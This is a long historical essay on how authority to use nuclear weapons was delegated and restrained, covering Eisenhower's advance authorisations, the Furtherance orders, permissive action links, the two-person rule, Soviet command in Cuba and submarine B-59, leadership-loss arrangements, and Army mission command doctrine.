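The worst result was a newspaper story. But a trusted commander had interpreted an unclear order in the way that let him carry on, whereas Eisenhower was counting on his commanders to ask when in doubt.

Secrecy also kept the policy from people who might have found its faults. According to Burr's *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (2012), even analysts writing top secret studies of weaknesses in the command network were not free to discuss advance authorisations, so they could not examine what an officer could do with nuclear weapons once a link had failed.

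### Kennedy leaves the instructions in place

John F. Kennedy learned of the instructions before he took office in January 1961. Burr (2025) writes that General Andrew Goodpaster, a White House aide, showed Kennedy a booklet about the instructions while explaining the emergency papers that a military aide carried for the president. That month, Ellsberg also briefed McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's new national security adviser, on several ways a nuclear war might start by accident. Ellsberg recalls that Bundy was most interested to hear that officers below the president might launch without a direct order.

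In the same month Bundy warned Kennedy about such "decisions-in-advance". In a passage that the National Security Archive quotes, he wrote that a subordinate commander who faced "a substantial Russian military action" and could not reach the president could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". The Russian action did not have to be nuclear.

Bundy's warning seems to corroborate Ellsberg's account, but it may be partly based on Ellsberg's briefing. It also does not show how far down the chain of command the authority had gone. Every officer is subordinate to the president, so Bundy's "subordinate commander" could have been Felt himself or a major at an airfield.

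Kennedy let the instructions stand because, according to Ellsberg, he did not want to reverse a decision by the "great commander" who had preceded him. Inertia probably helped too, since keeping the instructions required no action, while revoking them would have meant overruling a five-star general on a military question and then telling that general's commanders.

Kennedy did tighten control in other ways. Early in 1962 he asked the Joint Chiefs for a procedure that would let him order an immediate nuclear strike without prior staff work at the Pentagon. A president who can give orders quickly has less need of commanders who act without them, at least while the president is alive and in contact. Kennedy and his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, also had the war plan's single massive attack divided into several options. The advance instructions remained unchanged through the Berlin crisis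 of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

### Gerhart's question in the Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis tested the oldest of Eisenhower's permissions, the one for air defence. American planners had not considered a bomber attack from the south. Soviet Il-28 bombers in Cuba now threatened the southeastern United States, and there were no anti-aircraft missiles in or near Florida. On 24 October General John Gerhart, the head of the North American Air Defense Command, ordered a mobile battalion of Nike-Hercules missiles to travel by train from Fort Bliss, Texas, to the Miami area. These ground-launched anti-aircraft missiles could carry either nuclear or high-explosive warheads.

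Gerhart now had two sets of orders that seemed to conflict. Under the 1956 permission, his forces could use nuclear weapons against bombers in certain emergencies. But Atlantic Command had an operational plan that would take effect if war broke out, and its rules of engagement for the Florida area allowed only high explosives.

In a cable dated 27 October, Gerhart asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff which orders applied. If Soviet bombers came in from Cuba, he thought it "imperative to use weapons with maximum kill capability". He reminded them of his existing authority and asked whether the Atlantic plan had changed it. He also told them that in most places his Nike-Hercules units had no high-explosive warheads.

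The Joint Chiefs answered that air defence forces in the Florida area were to use only non-nuclear weapons unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack. In that case, crews could use nuclear weapons to destroy hostile aircraft. Crews would therefore be limited to conventional weapons against a few bombers from Cuba if nothing was happening anywhere else, but could use nuclear weapons if other bombers were crossing the Arctic at the same time.

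This was a sensible way to keep a local fight from turning nuclear, but it would have been hard to apply. During a raid, the people applying it would have had to learn what was happening thousands of miles away and decide whether it amounted to a pattern. If a general attack began with the bombers from Cuba, there would not yet be a pattern to see.

The next day Lieutenant General Theodore Parker, on duty in the Joint Chiefs' war room, asked his subordinates to find out whether Gerhart was right about the warheads. According to the log, the answer was "For the most part this is true." There were two high-explosive warheads at each of 34 sites, or 68 in all. The battalion on its way to Florida could follow the order because all 72 of its missiles had high-explosive warheads. At most other sites, crews under the same order could have fired two missiles at most.

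The historian Christopher Bright concludes that senior defence officials wanted a conventional response without realising how completely the plans and deployments depended on nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs could withdraw permission by cable in a day, but replacing the warheads would have taken longer. If the bombers had flown north past Florida, commanders might have had to choose between breaking a new restriction and letting them through.

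Gerhart handled conflicting orders better than Partridge had. He thought he needed nuclear weapons and had standing permission to use them, but he asked whether that permission still held. He could ask because the crisis lasted for days and the lines to Washington worked. Eisenhower had written his instructions for emergencies in which a commander might have neither the time to ask nor a working line.

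### Renewal and denial in 1964

After the Cuban crisis McNamara concluded that predelegation was "not in the US interest". In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might confuse an accidental nuclear launch or explosion with an all-out attack. He thought only the president should decide to launch in response to an apparent nuclear attack. The National Security Archive suggests that he may have had the crisis in mind, because the Air Force had blundered by test-firing an intercontinental missile during it.

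Even so, in March 1964 McNamara recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions. He attached one observation, in which he may have repeated his doubts or explained why he had set them aside, but government reviewers blacked it out when they released his memorandum.

The Joint Chiefs had briefed Johnson on the update on 4 March. Handwritten notes by his military aide, General Chester Clifton, set out who would decide if nobody could reach the president. The vice president came next, but that office had been vacant since Kennedy's assassination, and the notes then gave the decision to McNamara. By law, the Speaker of the House was next in line. Burr thinks Johnson and his advisers were assuming that the decision would stay with the president and the secretary of defense. If they had had to use this arrangement, two people could each have claimed the authority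 to give the order.

Johnson approved the instructions on 26 March. Later that year Barry Goldwater, his Republican opponent in the presidential election, spoke publicly about commanders' advance authority. Johnson denied that any such authority existed.

This was untrue, and for air defence it contradicted what Partridge and *The New York Times* had already published. It was also risky, because Eisenhower knew the facts. On 22 September Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower brought "charges of deception". Bundy's summary of the instructions is dated 23 September. According to the National Security Archive, Johnson never corrected the record.

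The denial misled voters about who could start a nuclear war, in an election where that was an issue. It may also have weakened deterrence, since a Soviet planner who believed Johnson would have had reason to think that nobody could retaliate after a strike on Washington. In an interview carried by the radio station KMUW (2017), Ellsberg described as "a myth" the belief, which he said most people still hold, that an authentic launch message could come only from the president.

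### The Furtherance orders and the change of October 1968

By March 1964 the instructions had a code name, "Furtherance". Their full text is still secret. According to a record of a White House meeting on 14 October 1968, they required commanders to carry out a nearly automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing this, and he approved the new version the next day.

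| Attack during which the president is killed or missing | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise nuclear attack by one country | Full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China | A response against the responsible country, which could be limited |
| Small or accidental nuclear attack | The same full attack on both | A limited response against the responsible country |
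| Conventional attack | The same full attack on both | A conventional response |

Under the old version, a single Soviet missile launched by mistake could have destroyed Washington and set off an attack on every major target in the Soviet Union and China, even if China had nothing to do with the launch. McNamara had described such a mistake in 1963. Burr cites an estimate that the war plan of the early 1960s would have killed 104 million Chinese and 108 million Soviets. Ellsberg remembers a higher figure from a chart that the Joint Chiefs gave Kennedy in 1961, which put the two countries' combined deaths at 275 million within hours and 325 million within six months.

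Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy as national security adviser, told Johnson the change was essential. "This was dangerous," he said of the existing orders. The Joint Chiefs agreed with him, so the military was not insisting on wider powers.

The orders described at this meeting seem harsher than those in Bundy's 1964 summary. Bundy wrote that commanders responding to an assault on American forces abroad could not automatically strike the Soviet Union, and he did not mention China. The two accounts may describe different cases, since the 1968 discussion concerned an attack that left the president dead or missing. The instructions may also have told commanders when to act and left the list of targets to a separate war plan. Johnson's advisers said a nuclear response to a conventional attack was "now in the plan", but Burr is unsure which plan they meant.

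In either case the orders had fallen behind American strategy. The original war plan treated the communist countries as one enemy. General David Shoup, the Marine Corps commandant, objected that it was "unfair" to attack China if it had done nothing. The next major version, SIOP-63, let the president hold back attacks on any country on the target list. The 1964 instructions apparently had no similar exemption for China. For several years the president could have spared China, but a commander acting after the president's death had no explicit direction to do so, even though the commander would probably have known less about who had attacked.

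Policy on conventional attacks had also changed. McNamara had advised both Kennedy and Johnson against using nuclear weapons first. In 1967 the defence ministers of NATO, the Western military alliance, approved a strategy that moved away from an automatic nuclear response to a Soviet invasion. Furtherance still called for an automatic nuclear response until October 1968.

Standing orders can therefore outlive the strategy behind them. Lists of withheld documents show that Rostow and others at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon exchanged papers about Furtherance from 1965 to 1967, but the old orders stayed in force as long as they had not agreed on a replacement. If the orders had expired whenever a new president took office or planners revised the war plan, someone would have had to compare them with current policy and decide whether to renew them. But orders that expire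 could lapse during a crisis and leave commanders without authority when they need it.

The revision Johnson signed could not take effect until every commander in chief had been briefed and the Joint Chiefs had set a date. The briefings took place on 4 November, so the orders Rostow had called dangerous remained in force for at least 20 days after he signed. The date the Joint Chiefs chose is still secret. The delay made sense because several commanders relied on the same instructions, and if some had switched early, two of them might have answered the same attack under different rules.

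Predelegation continued under the new orders, which included a reminder of the air defence authority in effect since 1956. For the commands with the largest nuclear responsibilities, including Pacific Command, the orders also set out how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if the commander was unavailable. This is the closest official parallel to what Ellsberg described under Felt, but it kept the authority with one person at a time, whereas in Ellsberg's account Felt had given it to several subordinates at once.

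### What is known about the period since 1968

The public record is thinner for the years after Johnson left office. His staff appears to have handed the Furtherance papers to Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, but the available documents do not show whether Nixon changed the orders. Research by Bruce Blair, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, indicates that some form of predelegation continued at least through the late 1980s. By then the air defence permission had lost its purpose, because the United States had retired its last nuclear anti-aircraft weapons in 1986.

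Ellsberg's claims about Presidents Richard Nixon, Jimmy Carter and their successors became firmer over the years. In 1977 he said he had heard that Nixon renewed the authorisation with some modifications, but did not know the situation under Carter. In *The Doomsday Machine Summary* he states that both presidents continued it, and that "almost certainly" every president since has done so.

For the present day, Ellsberg relies mostly on an argument from deterrence. In a passage quoted in a review by the Arms Control Association, he reasons that officials outside Washington must be able to launch a retaliatory strike, because otherwise an enemy could prevent one by destroying the capital. This is persuasive, but it does not establish that those officials are military commanders, since a president's civilian successor could give the order from somewhere else. Ellsberg allows that presidents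 may have made such an arrangement, at least nominally.

Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether predelegation survived or whether plans for keeping the government running after an attack had replaced it. In 1998 the National Security Archive had treated officials' reluctance to release more of Eisenhower's instructions as a sign that the subject was still sensitive. This reluctance is weak evidence that such instructions remain in force, because reviewers have also withheld things that nobody disputes. In a Joint Chiefs' cable from October 1968, they blacked out an opening paragraph on the president's control over carrying out the nuclear war plan, although the government had already released that paragraph in the late 1990s.

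## Locks, consent rules and plans for losing the leadership

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code that higher authority holds. A lock like this on each bomb would have stopped the major whom Ellsberg met at Kunsan, whether or not he had permission to launch.

### The order to lock weapons in Europe

The Kennedy administration wanted such locks first for American weapons stationed with NATO allies. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy wondered whether American control of these weapons "actually conformed to law". Officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a psychotic individual might try to fire one. Kennedy and Bundy sent the allies no more weapons until plans for the locks were under way.

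On 6 June 1962 Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those for American forces. His order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), adopted the widest of five programmes his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out eight days earlier. The narrowest would have covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert.

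Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, each technically harder than the last:

- stop a psychotic individual;
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle;
- make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

He thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against an individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not fully stop someone who had captured a weapon from using it, because they might bypass the lock. Preventing that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when anyone tampered with it.

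Bombs and longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock that opened with a preset number. On bombs that were hard to refit, technicians would instead put a combination lock over the arming-plug socket. Wiesner had no lock to offer for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon so small that troops might take it close to the front, which made it perhaps the weapon an enemy was most likely to overrun.

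### Who releases the code

Once weapons had locks, a commander with predelegated authority needed a number to open the lock, as well as a weapon and the right conditions. Wiesner called this "a communication and management problem" and said that any level of command could hold the number, down to the American officer guarding the weapon.

If only Washington holds the code, predelegation fails, because a commander who has lost contact with the president cannot get it. If the predelegated commander holds the code, the force can still fire after the leadership in Washington is lost, and the lock stops anyone below the commander from firing without it. This arrangement would have enforced Eisenhower's limits on subdelegation better than any wording in his instructions, but it would not have restrained the commander. Feaver and Geers found this weakness in every technical safeguard. If the officer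 beside the weapon holds the code, the lock protects against thieves but does almost nothing to restrain that officer.

A government can also keep the codes with its top leaders in peacetime and release them to commanders in a crisis, a form of what Arceneaux calls conditional control. Wiesner pointed out that releasing them to the field would return both readiness and the degree of control to what they were before the locks. Someone also has to decide when to release them. Commanders may be unable to answer a real attack if the codes come too late, and more people can fire on a false report if they come too early. A release is also harder to undo than an order, because a president can revoke permission by cable, but an officer who has learned the code can use it until someone resets the lock.

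Feaver's paradox of control may apply to locks too. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, later wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, the locks gave Washington no control.

### Two people and a valid order

Under the American two-person rule, nobody may work alone on a nuclear weapon, and each person present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Launch crews follow the same principle. In a Minuteman control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

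Requiring consent reduces the risk of wrongful firing that subdelegation increases. Suppose each officer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly deciding to fire. If ten officers can each act alone, the chance that at least one does so is about one in a hundred. If two officers must agree and their errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful firing is one in a million. But the rule makes it more likely that a valid order won't be carried out. If each officer has a 2 per cent chance of being unable or unwilling to carry out a valid order, the pair will fail almost 4 per cent of the time.

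The one-in-a-million figure is too optimistic because the officers' errors are rarely independent. Two people who sit in the same room and receive the same false message are likely to make the same mistake. Adding a second person therefore protects well against madness or malice, but much less well against bad information.

Authentication has a similar limit. A crew checks that an order came from someone entitled to give it by comparing the code in the order with one the crew received earlier. This doesn't show whether that person has been misled, so Eisenhower also required commanders to authenticate reports of an attack.

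It can also block a legitimate leader. American presidents carry their personal codes on a card. When a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, the aide with the emergency satchel was left behind at the hotel, and Reagan lost the card during treatment. Burr writes that it turned up in a shoe, but Knight-Boyle writes that the FBI recovered it from a hospital rubbish bin. Bill Clinton's codes were reportedly missing for months.

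### General Pliyev's warheads in Cuba

Early Soviet weapons had no such locks. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the Soviet military relied at first on central storage, the ordinary chain of command and codes that authenticated an order. In peacetime, storage gave much of the protection that a lock would, because special units held the warheads until they were ordered to release them. It gave much less protection in Cuba in 1962, where the warheads were on an island that the Americans might invade.

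The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 Soviet tactical warheads in Cuba in 1962: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs for Il-28 aircraft. General Issa Pliyev, who commanded the Soviet forces on the island, needed a direct order from Moscow to use the larger missiles aimed at the United States. The archive believes his officers could not physically fire those missiles without codes from Moscow, but Podvig's account suggests that such codes may only have shown that an order was genuine. Pliyev's forces were certainly able to fire the tactical weapons.

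Whether he had permission is less clear. A draft order of 8 September would have let commanders in Cuba use tactical nuclear weapons against an American attack if they could not reach Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. In 1992 General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, said that Malinovsky had given the same permission orally before the commanders left, and other Soviet veterans agreed.

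According to the archive, Khrushchev probably had not approved the draft, but Soviet troops would in all likelihood still have used the weapons against a landing. The historian Sergey Radchenko is more doubtful. He writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Pliyev "probably" had no predelegated authority, and that even a commander who had it might not have used it. Yet he said in a Meduza interview, *Closer now than ever* (2024), that Khrushchev "withdrew the authority" from Pliyev, which implies that Pliyev had once had it. An unsigned draft and recollections from 30 years later cannot settle whether he did, but they suggest that several officers believed they had permission. Without a lock, that belief could have been enough for them to use the weapons.

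On 22 October, while waiting for Kennedy to speak about Cuba, Soviet leaders considered letting Pliyev use tactical nuclear weapons against an airborne assault. *Presidium Protocol 60* (Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union, 1962) records that they postponed the decision at Malinovsky's suggestion. According to notes of the session, he warned that the other side might otherwise "be given grounds for using atomic weaponry".

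At 11.30 that night, Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel a landing with all his forces except the missile division and "all Beloborodov's cargo", meaning the nuclear warheads. The order, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (Malinovsky, 1962), used code names for both men. On 27 October Malinovsky sent a blunter cable, which "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev could not use nuclear weapons from missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas or aircraft without orders from Moscow, and asked him to confirm receipt.

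He had good reason to ask, because a prohibition works only if the commander receives it. Radchenko told Meduza that war might have begun before Khrushchev's instructions reached Pliyev, who could then have authorised the use of tactical weapons in the confusion. If communications fail, a locked weapon stays unusable, but a commander with an unlocked one has only his last understanding of his orders to guide him. The Joint Chiefs also relied on a cable that week to restrict Gerhart's air defence crews.

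Pliyev's forces were also becoming more able to fire as Moscow tightened the rules. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet troops unloaded more tactical warheads from the ship *Aleksandrovsk* on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October, because Moscow still planned to leave those weapons in Cuba. American intelligence did not detect any of the warheads, so they could not have deterred an invasion but could have turned one into a nuclear war.

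### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines also sailed for Cuba that October, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American ships tracked one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Its batteries held "practically zero" charge, according to the introduction to *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, and it surfaced that night among its pursuers. American deck logs record the pursuit and the surfacing. The evidence about the torpedo comes from recollections that Soviet veterans made public more than 30 years later.

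In the best-known version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo while the submarine was still underwater. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, said in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world" (Lawrence Journal-World, *Papers*). But in an Associated Press story about a Russian book on the submarines, Savitsky mastered his own anger and brought the submarine up (Isachenkov, *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*).

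Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, told a third version in 2012. He said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. Low-flying aircraft, searchlights and gunfire convinced Savitsky that he was under attack, and he called for an emergency dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back. In this version, which the National Security Archive follows, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

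Ketov was not on B-59, and none of the crew members who described the order witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov witnessed it, but in his only known public account, a talk in 1997, he did not mention a nuclear torpedo or say that he had intervened. He said that a commander in Savitsky's position could have dived instinctively and taken the gunfire for war, but that within a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the aircraft was firing past the boat. The commanders did not mention the incident in their draft report from December 1962, but they may have wanted to hide it.

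In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, Voorhees (2023) compared nine published accounts and found many contradictions. He concludes that nobody on the scene deserves to be called the man who saved the world, and that the peaceful outcome was not due to luck. Radchenko had hoped that files Russia declassified in 2022 would clear up Arkhipov's role, but they contained nothing about it. The records of the submarine operation are still closed.

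It is also uncertain whether B-59 had a consent rule. Peace News reports a version in which Savitsky needed the agreement of both Arkhipov and the political officer. According to The Past, a history magazine, the captain could use the torpedo if he believed he was under attack. The evidence does not establish that several officers had to agree, although people sometimes cite B-59 as proof that such a requirement prevented a nuclear war. It is well established that a frightened, exhausted crew had a nuclear weapon and was out of touch with Moscow.

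### What one peaceful crisis can show

The fact that nobody used a nuclear weapon in October 1962 is only weak evidence that the arrangements were safe. Suppose one historian puts the chance of nuclear use in such a crisis at 1 per cent and another puts it at 33 per cent. A peaceful ending is 99 per cent likely on the first estimate and 67 per cent likely on the second, so it favours the first by only about three to two.

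The details of a near miss can be more informative than its outcome. Hellman compares a crisis to a coin toss in which an observer learns more from seeing the coin teeter on its edge than from seeing how it lands. He thinks the coin clearly teetered in 1962, and cites Kennedy's later estimate that the odds of war had been between one in three and even. But this method needs reliable details. Radchenko quotes another historian's judgement that the chance of B-59 starting a nuclear war was "exceedingly small", and says nobody can put a number on something that did not happen.

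The stronger evidence is that the Soviet leaders sent Pliyev two prohibitions in five days, presumably because they were not sure he would wait for orders.

### If an attack kills the leaders

A strike on the leadership is the hardest case of the always/never dilemma for a force in which only the top leaders hold the codes. Predelegating authority to commanders is one remedy, and the table compares four others.

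| Arrangement | Who decides | On what evidence | Error it makes likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| US succession and alternate command posts | The highest surviving lawful successor | Confirmation that the president is dead or unable to act, and reports of the attack | Missed action, while officers find and brief the successor |
| Britain's letters of last resort | The prime minister in advance, or the submarine commander if the letter leaves it open | The commander's checks that the British state no longer functions | Mistaken action if the letter orders retaliation; missed action if it forbids it |
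| Soviet Perimeter system | Leaders first enable it; officers at a reserve post then decide | Nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the leadership and General Staff | Missed action, if the leaders die before enabling it |
| North Korea's 2022 law | Kim Jong Un, through a plan made in advance | An attack that endangers the nuclear command system | Mistaken action |

Succession keeps the decision with a civilian, but that person may be the least prepared of anyone involved. Early in Kennedy's presidency, military aides sent Vice President Johnson a satchel of emergency papers, and he had it sent back. When Kennedy was shot in Dallas in 1963, the warrant officer carrying the president's satchel was at the back of the motorcade, and Pentagon officials worried about where he was. The officer caught up with Johnson at the hospital, and Johnson got his first briefing on the flight home. According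 to Burr, vice presidents began regularly receiving their own satchel during Jimmy Carter's presidency.

Alternate command posts protect a successor's ability to pass on decisions. Eisenhower's staff planned to move the president to sites such as Mount Weather, in Virginia. From 1961 Strategic Air Command also kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, with a general aboard, in case an attack destroyed its headquarters. Neither measure helps if nobody can find out which successor is alive.

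Each new British prime minister handwrites instructions to the commanders of the country's four ballistic missile submarines in case the government is destroyed. The letters stay sealed in safes on board. The reported choices are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to let the commander judge, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. A commander may open the letter only after concluding that the government has been destroyed, and one reported check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

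British submarines can fire without a code from London, so the safeguards are the crew's procedures and the commander's patience. A submerged submarine is very hard to find, so the commander can spend hours or days checking before acting. Eisenhower's commanders, whose bases might have been under attack, did not have that time. The prime minister's letters are also secret, so an enemy cannot count on restraint even if the letters order it.

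The Soviet Union combined a kind of lock with a kind of predelegation. Podvig explains that Soviet strategic forces could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. If warning systems reported an attack, the top political and military leaders would confer and could send a "preliminary command" that opened the communication channels. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone ordered a launch.

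Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was a backup for sending the launch order. Its command missiles would transmit the order directly to the silos while in flight. The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if its officers confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central post. In the 1980s officials discussed an automatic mode that they would switch on in a crisis and announce to the adversary. The idea lacked support among the leaders, and Podvig finds that the system never operated that way. It is unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

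Waiting for explosions before retaliating protected against false warnings like the one in September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported several American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Even if his superiors had believed the warning, normal procedure called for further confirmation before a launch. The Soviet military could wait because it planned to retaliate with whatever weapons survived. According to the assumptions in one document, only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

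North Korea's September 2022 law sets a much looser condition. It gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over nuclear weapons, but requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers the nuclear command system. Publishing the rule makes sense as deterrence, since South Korea openly plans to strike the North's leaders in a war. It is unclear whether "automatically" refers to a machine or to officers with standing orders. In either case, a conventional strike on a communications bunker could meet the condition while Kim was alive and trying to end the war.

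## Mission command: stating the aim and leaving the method open

North Korea's law fixes the response in advance, so it could require a strike that no longer served any purpose. Under mission command, the superior sets the aim and limits, and the subordinate chooses how to respond within them. Armies developed this approach for land battles, where orders go out of date within hours and one captain's mistake rarely loses a war.

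### Prussian origins and later legend

The US Army sets out its version in its 2019 manual, ADP 6-0. The manual's history begins with Napoleon's defeat of the Prussians at Jena in 1806 (misdated in the manual to 1809). Prussian reformers, from Gerhard von Scharnhorst to Helmuth von Moltke, realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, trusted no plan beyond the first encounter with the main enemy force. He wanted commanders to issue only essential orders, and thought the advantage of constant intervention "largely illusory". In this account, the German army wrote the resulting method, Auftragstaktik or "mission tactics", into its regulations in 1888.

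The historian David Stahel gives a more complicated account in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, based largely on German research by Stephan Leistenschneider and Marco Sigg. Scharnhorst's reforms provided at most a starting point. The decisive step came in December 1858, when Prince William, the new regent of Prussia, ordered his generals to stop superiors from intervening too early in their subordinates' work. Prince Friedrich Karl, who commanded an army corps, embraced the order. He liked to tell of a general who rebuked a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order, telling him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

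In the wars of 1864 to 1871, junior officers often moved without waiting for orders, and sometimes made up for their superiors' mistakes. But some commanders suppressed initiative, and some subordinates had to be urged to show any. Officers known as the "normal-tacticians" wanted standard drills instead. They feared that an infantry attack had become too complicated to hold together if each officer ran his part in his own way. The army decided against them in its 1888 regulations, but the argument continued until the army revised the regulations again in 1906.

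The Germans may not have practised Auftragstaktik much after that. An article in Task & Purpose, a military news site, describes German command in the First World War as authoritarian by default and decentralised for only a few months. It argues that the army "pretended to itself" that it practised mission command, and that this caused needless friction.

Sigg studied three divisions from the Second World War and found little independent action at the lower levels. Superiors could direct their subordinates closely because they had better radios and led from the front. A German training document from 1944 put obedience to orders at 95 per cent and departures from them at 5 per cent. Sigg's divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, so they may have had less room for initiative than attacking units.

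Senior generals took far more freedom than mission command allowed. Some ignored their orders and claimed they were still carrying out the order "to destroy the enemy", an aim broad enough to excuse almost anything. Sigg blames ambition, rivalry and a habit of overrating what an attack could achieve. Stahel concludes that there was never a golden age of Auftragstaktik.

The legend can mislead modern reformers, who will probably conclude that more delegation is always better if they compare a real army with an imaginary German one. Even the early German advocates Wilhelm von Blume and Sigismund von Schlichting warned against making independence an absolute rule. According to Task & Purpose's *4 Myths Of Mission Command Everyone Should Reconsider*, the Allies won the Second World War while giving this kind of freedom to the commanders of whole armies, a higher level than in the German system.

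### How the US Army adopted it

American regulations contained the basic idea as early as 1905. Orders were not to "trespass on the province of the subordinate". If the situation might change before an order arrived, the order was to stress the aim and leave the means open.

The Army combined these ideas in its doctrine much later. According to *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026), the Army's main operations manual defined commander's intent in 1993 and required every soldier to know the intent of the commanders two levels up. The term "mission command" entered Army doctrine in 2003. By 2012 the Army was using the term for a philosophy, a system and a group of staff functions, and officers disagreed about what it required of them. The 2019 edition brought back "command and control" as the general term and kept "mission command"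 for the Army's approach to it. This edition appears to still be in force, and Berntsen and colleagues were using its list of principles in October 2026.

That list has seven entries, which ADP 6-0 explains roughly as follows:

| Principle | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Competence | Leaders and teams know their jobs through training, education and experience |
| Mutual trust | Superiors, subordinates and neighbouring units have reason to rely on one another |
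| Shared understanding | Everyone has a similar picture of the situation, the problem and the purpose |
| Commander's intent | A short statement gives the purpose of the operation and the desired result |
| Mission orders | Orders emphasise the results and leave out how to achieve them |
| Disciplined initiative | Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then act within the intent |
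| Risk acceptance | Leaders weigh and accept risks, but do not gamble without reasonable information |

Armies find mission command easier to publish than to follow, partly because a commander can write an intent and a mission order in an evening, while competence and trust take years to build. The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* argues that the US Army wanted the German style of command but did not reform the way it selects and educates officers to match.

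### What a mission order contains

A mission order has the same five paragraphs as any other Army order: situation, mission, execution, sustainment (supplies and other support), and command and signal. The commander uses them to give the mission, which units work for whom, the intent, an outline plan, each unit's task and the reason for it, and as few coordinating instructions as possible. The right amount of detail depends on the operation. Helicopters landing troops need exact timings, but the troops need much less direction once they are on the ground.

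The intent is the most important part. It covers the purpose of the operation, the key tasks for the force as a whole, and the situation the commander wants at the end. Commanders write it themselves, keep it to a short paragraph, and deliver it in person if they can. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.

ADP 6-0 gives an example from the American Civil War. In April 1864 General Ulysses Grant told General William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. Grant left him "free to execute it" in his own way, but asked to see his plan. Sherman's reply added a promise to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, so Grant could tell that Sherman had understood the purpose. Eisenhower wanted the same assurance when he asked Gates to meet the nuclear commanders.

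The following invented order shows how an intent works. A brigade commander sends it to the captain of an infantry company:

> **Task:** Seize the road bridge by 06:00, so that the brigade can cross the river.
>
> **Intent:** The brigade must be across by noon to reach the town before enemy reinforcements do. At the end of the morning I want a crossing that our vehicles can use, with our troops holding both banks.
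>
> **Limit:** Do not go past the ridge east of the river. Our artillery will be firing there.

At 05:00 the captain's scouts report that the enemy has blown up the bridge, and the radio is not working. The company could still occupy the ruins by 06:00, as ordered, but the brigade would be stuck. The scouts have also found a ford two miles to the north, shallow enough for trucks. The captain follows the intent by taking the ford and holding both banks, and sends a messenger back because the brigade will have to change its route.

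Suppose the brigade had instead wanted the bridge in order to keep the enemy from crossing. The explosion would then have achieved most of that aim, and the captain should block the ford. "Seize the bridge" is the same task in both cases, so a captain who knew only the task could not tell whether to open or block the ford.

The intent and the limit also restrict the captain. If the captain found the road to the town empty and took the opportunity to press on, the company would walk into its own side's artillery fire. Under ADP 6-0, subordinates who want to depart from the plan must consider whether doing so would serve the superior's intent and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the rest of the operation.

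When orders no longer fit the situation, subordinates should report before departing from them if they have time. If they cannot reach the commander, or the opportunity will not last, they must depart from the orders without reporting first. If they are unsure whether to ask or act, they should act, provided they can stay within the commander's intent. Eisenhower's nuclear instructions instead favored asking, since commanders were to act alone only when there was "clearly" no time to ask.

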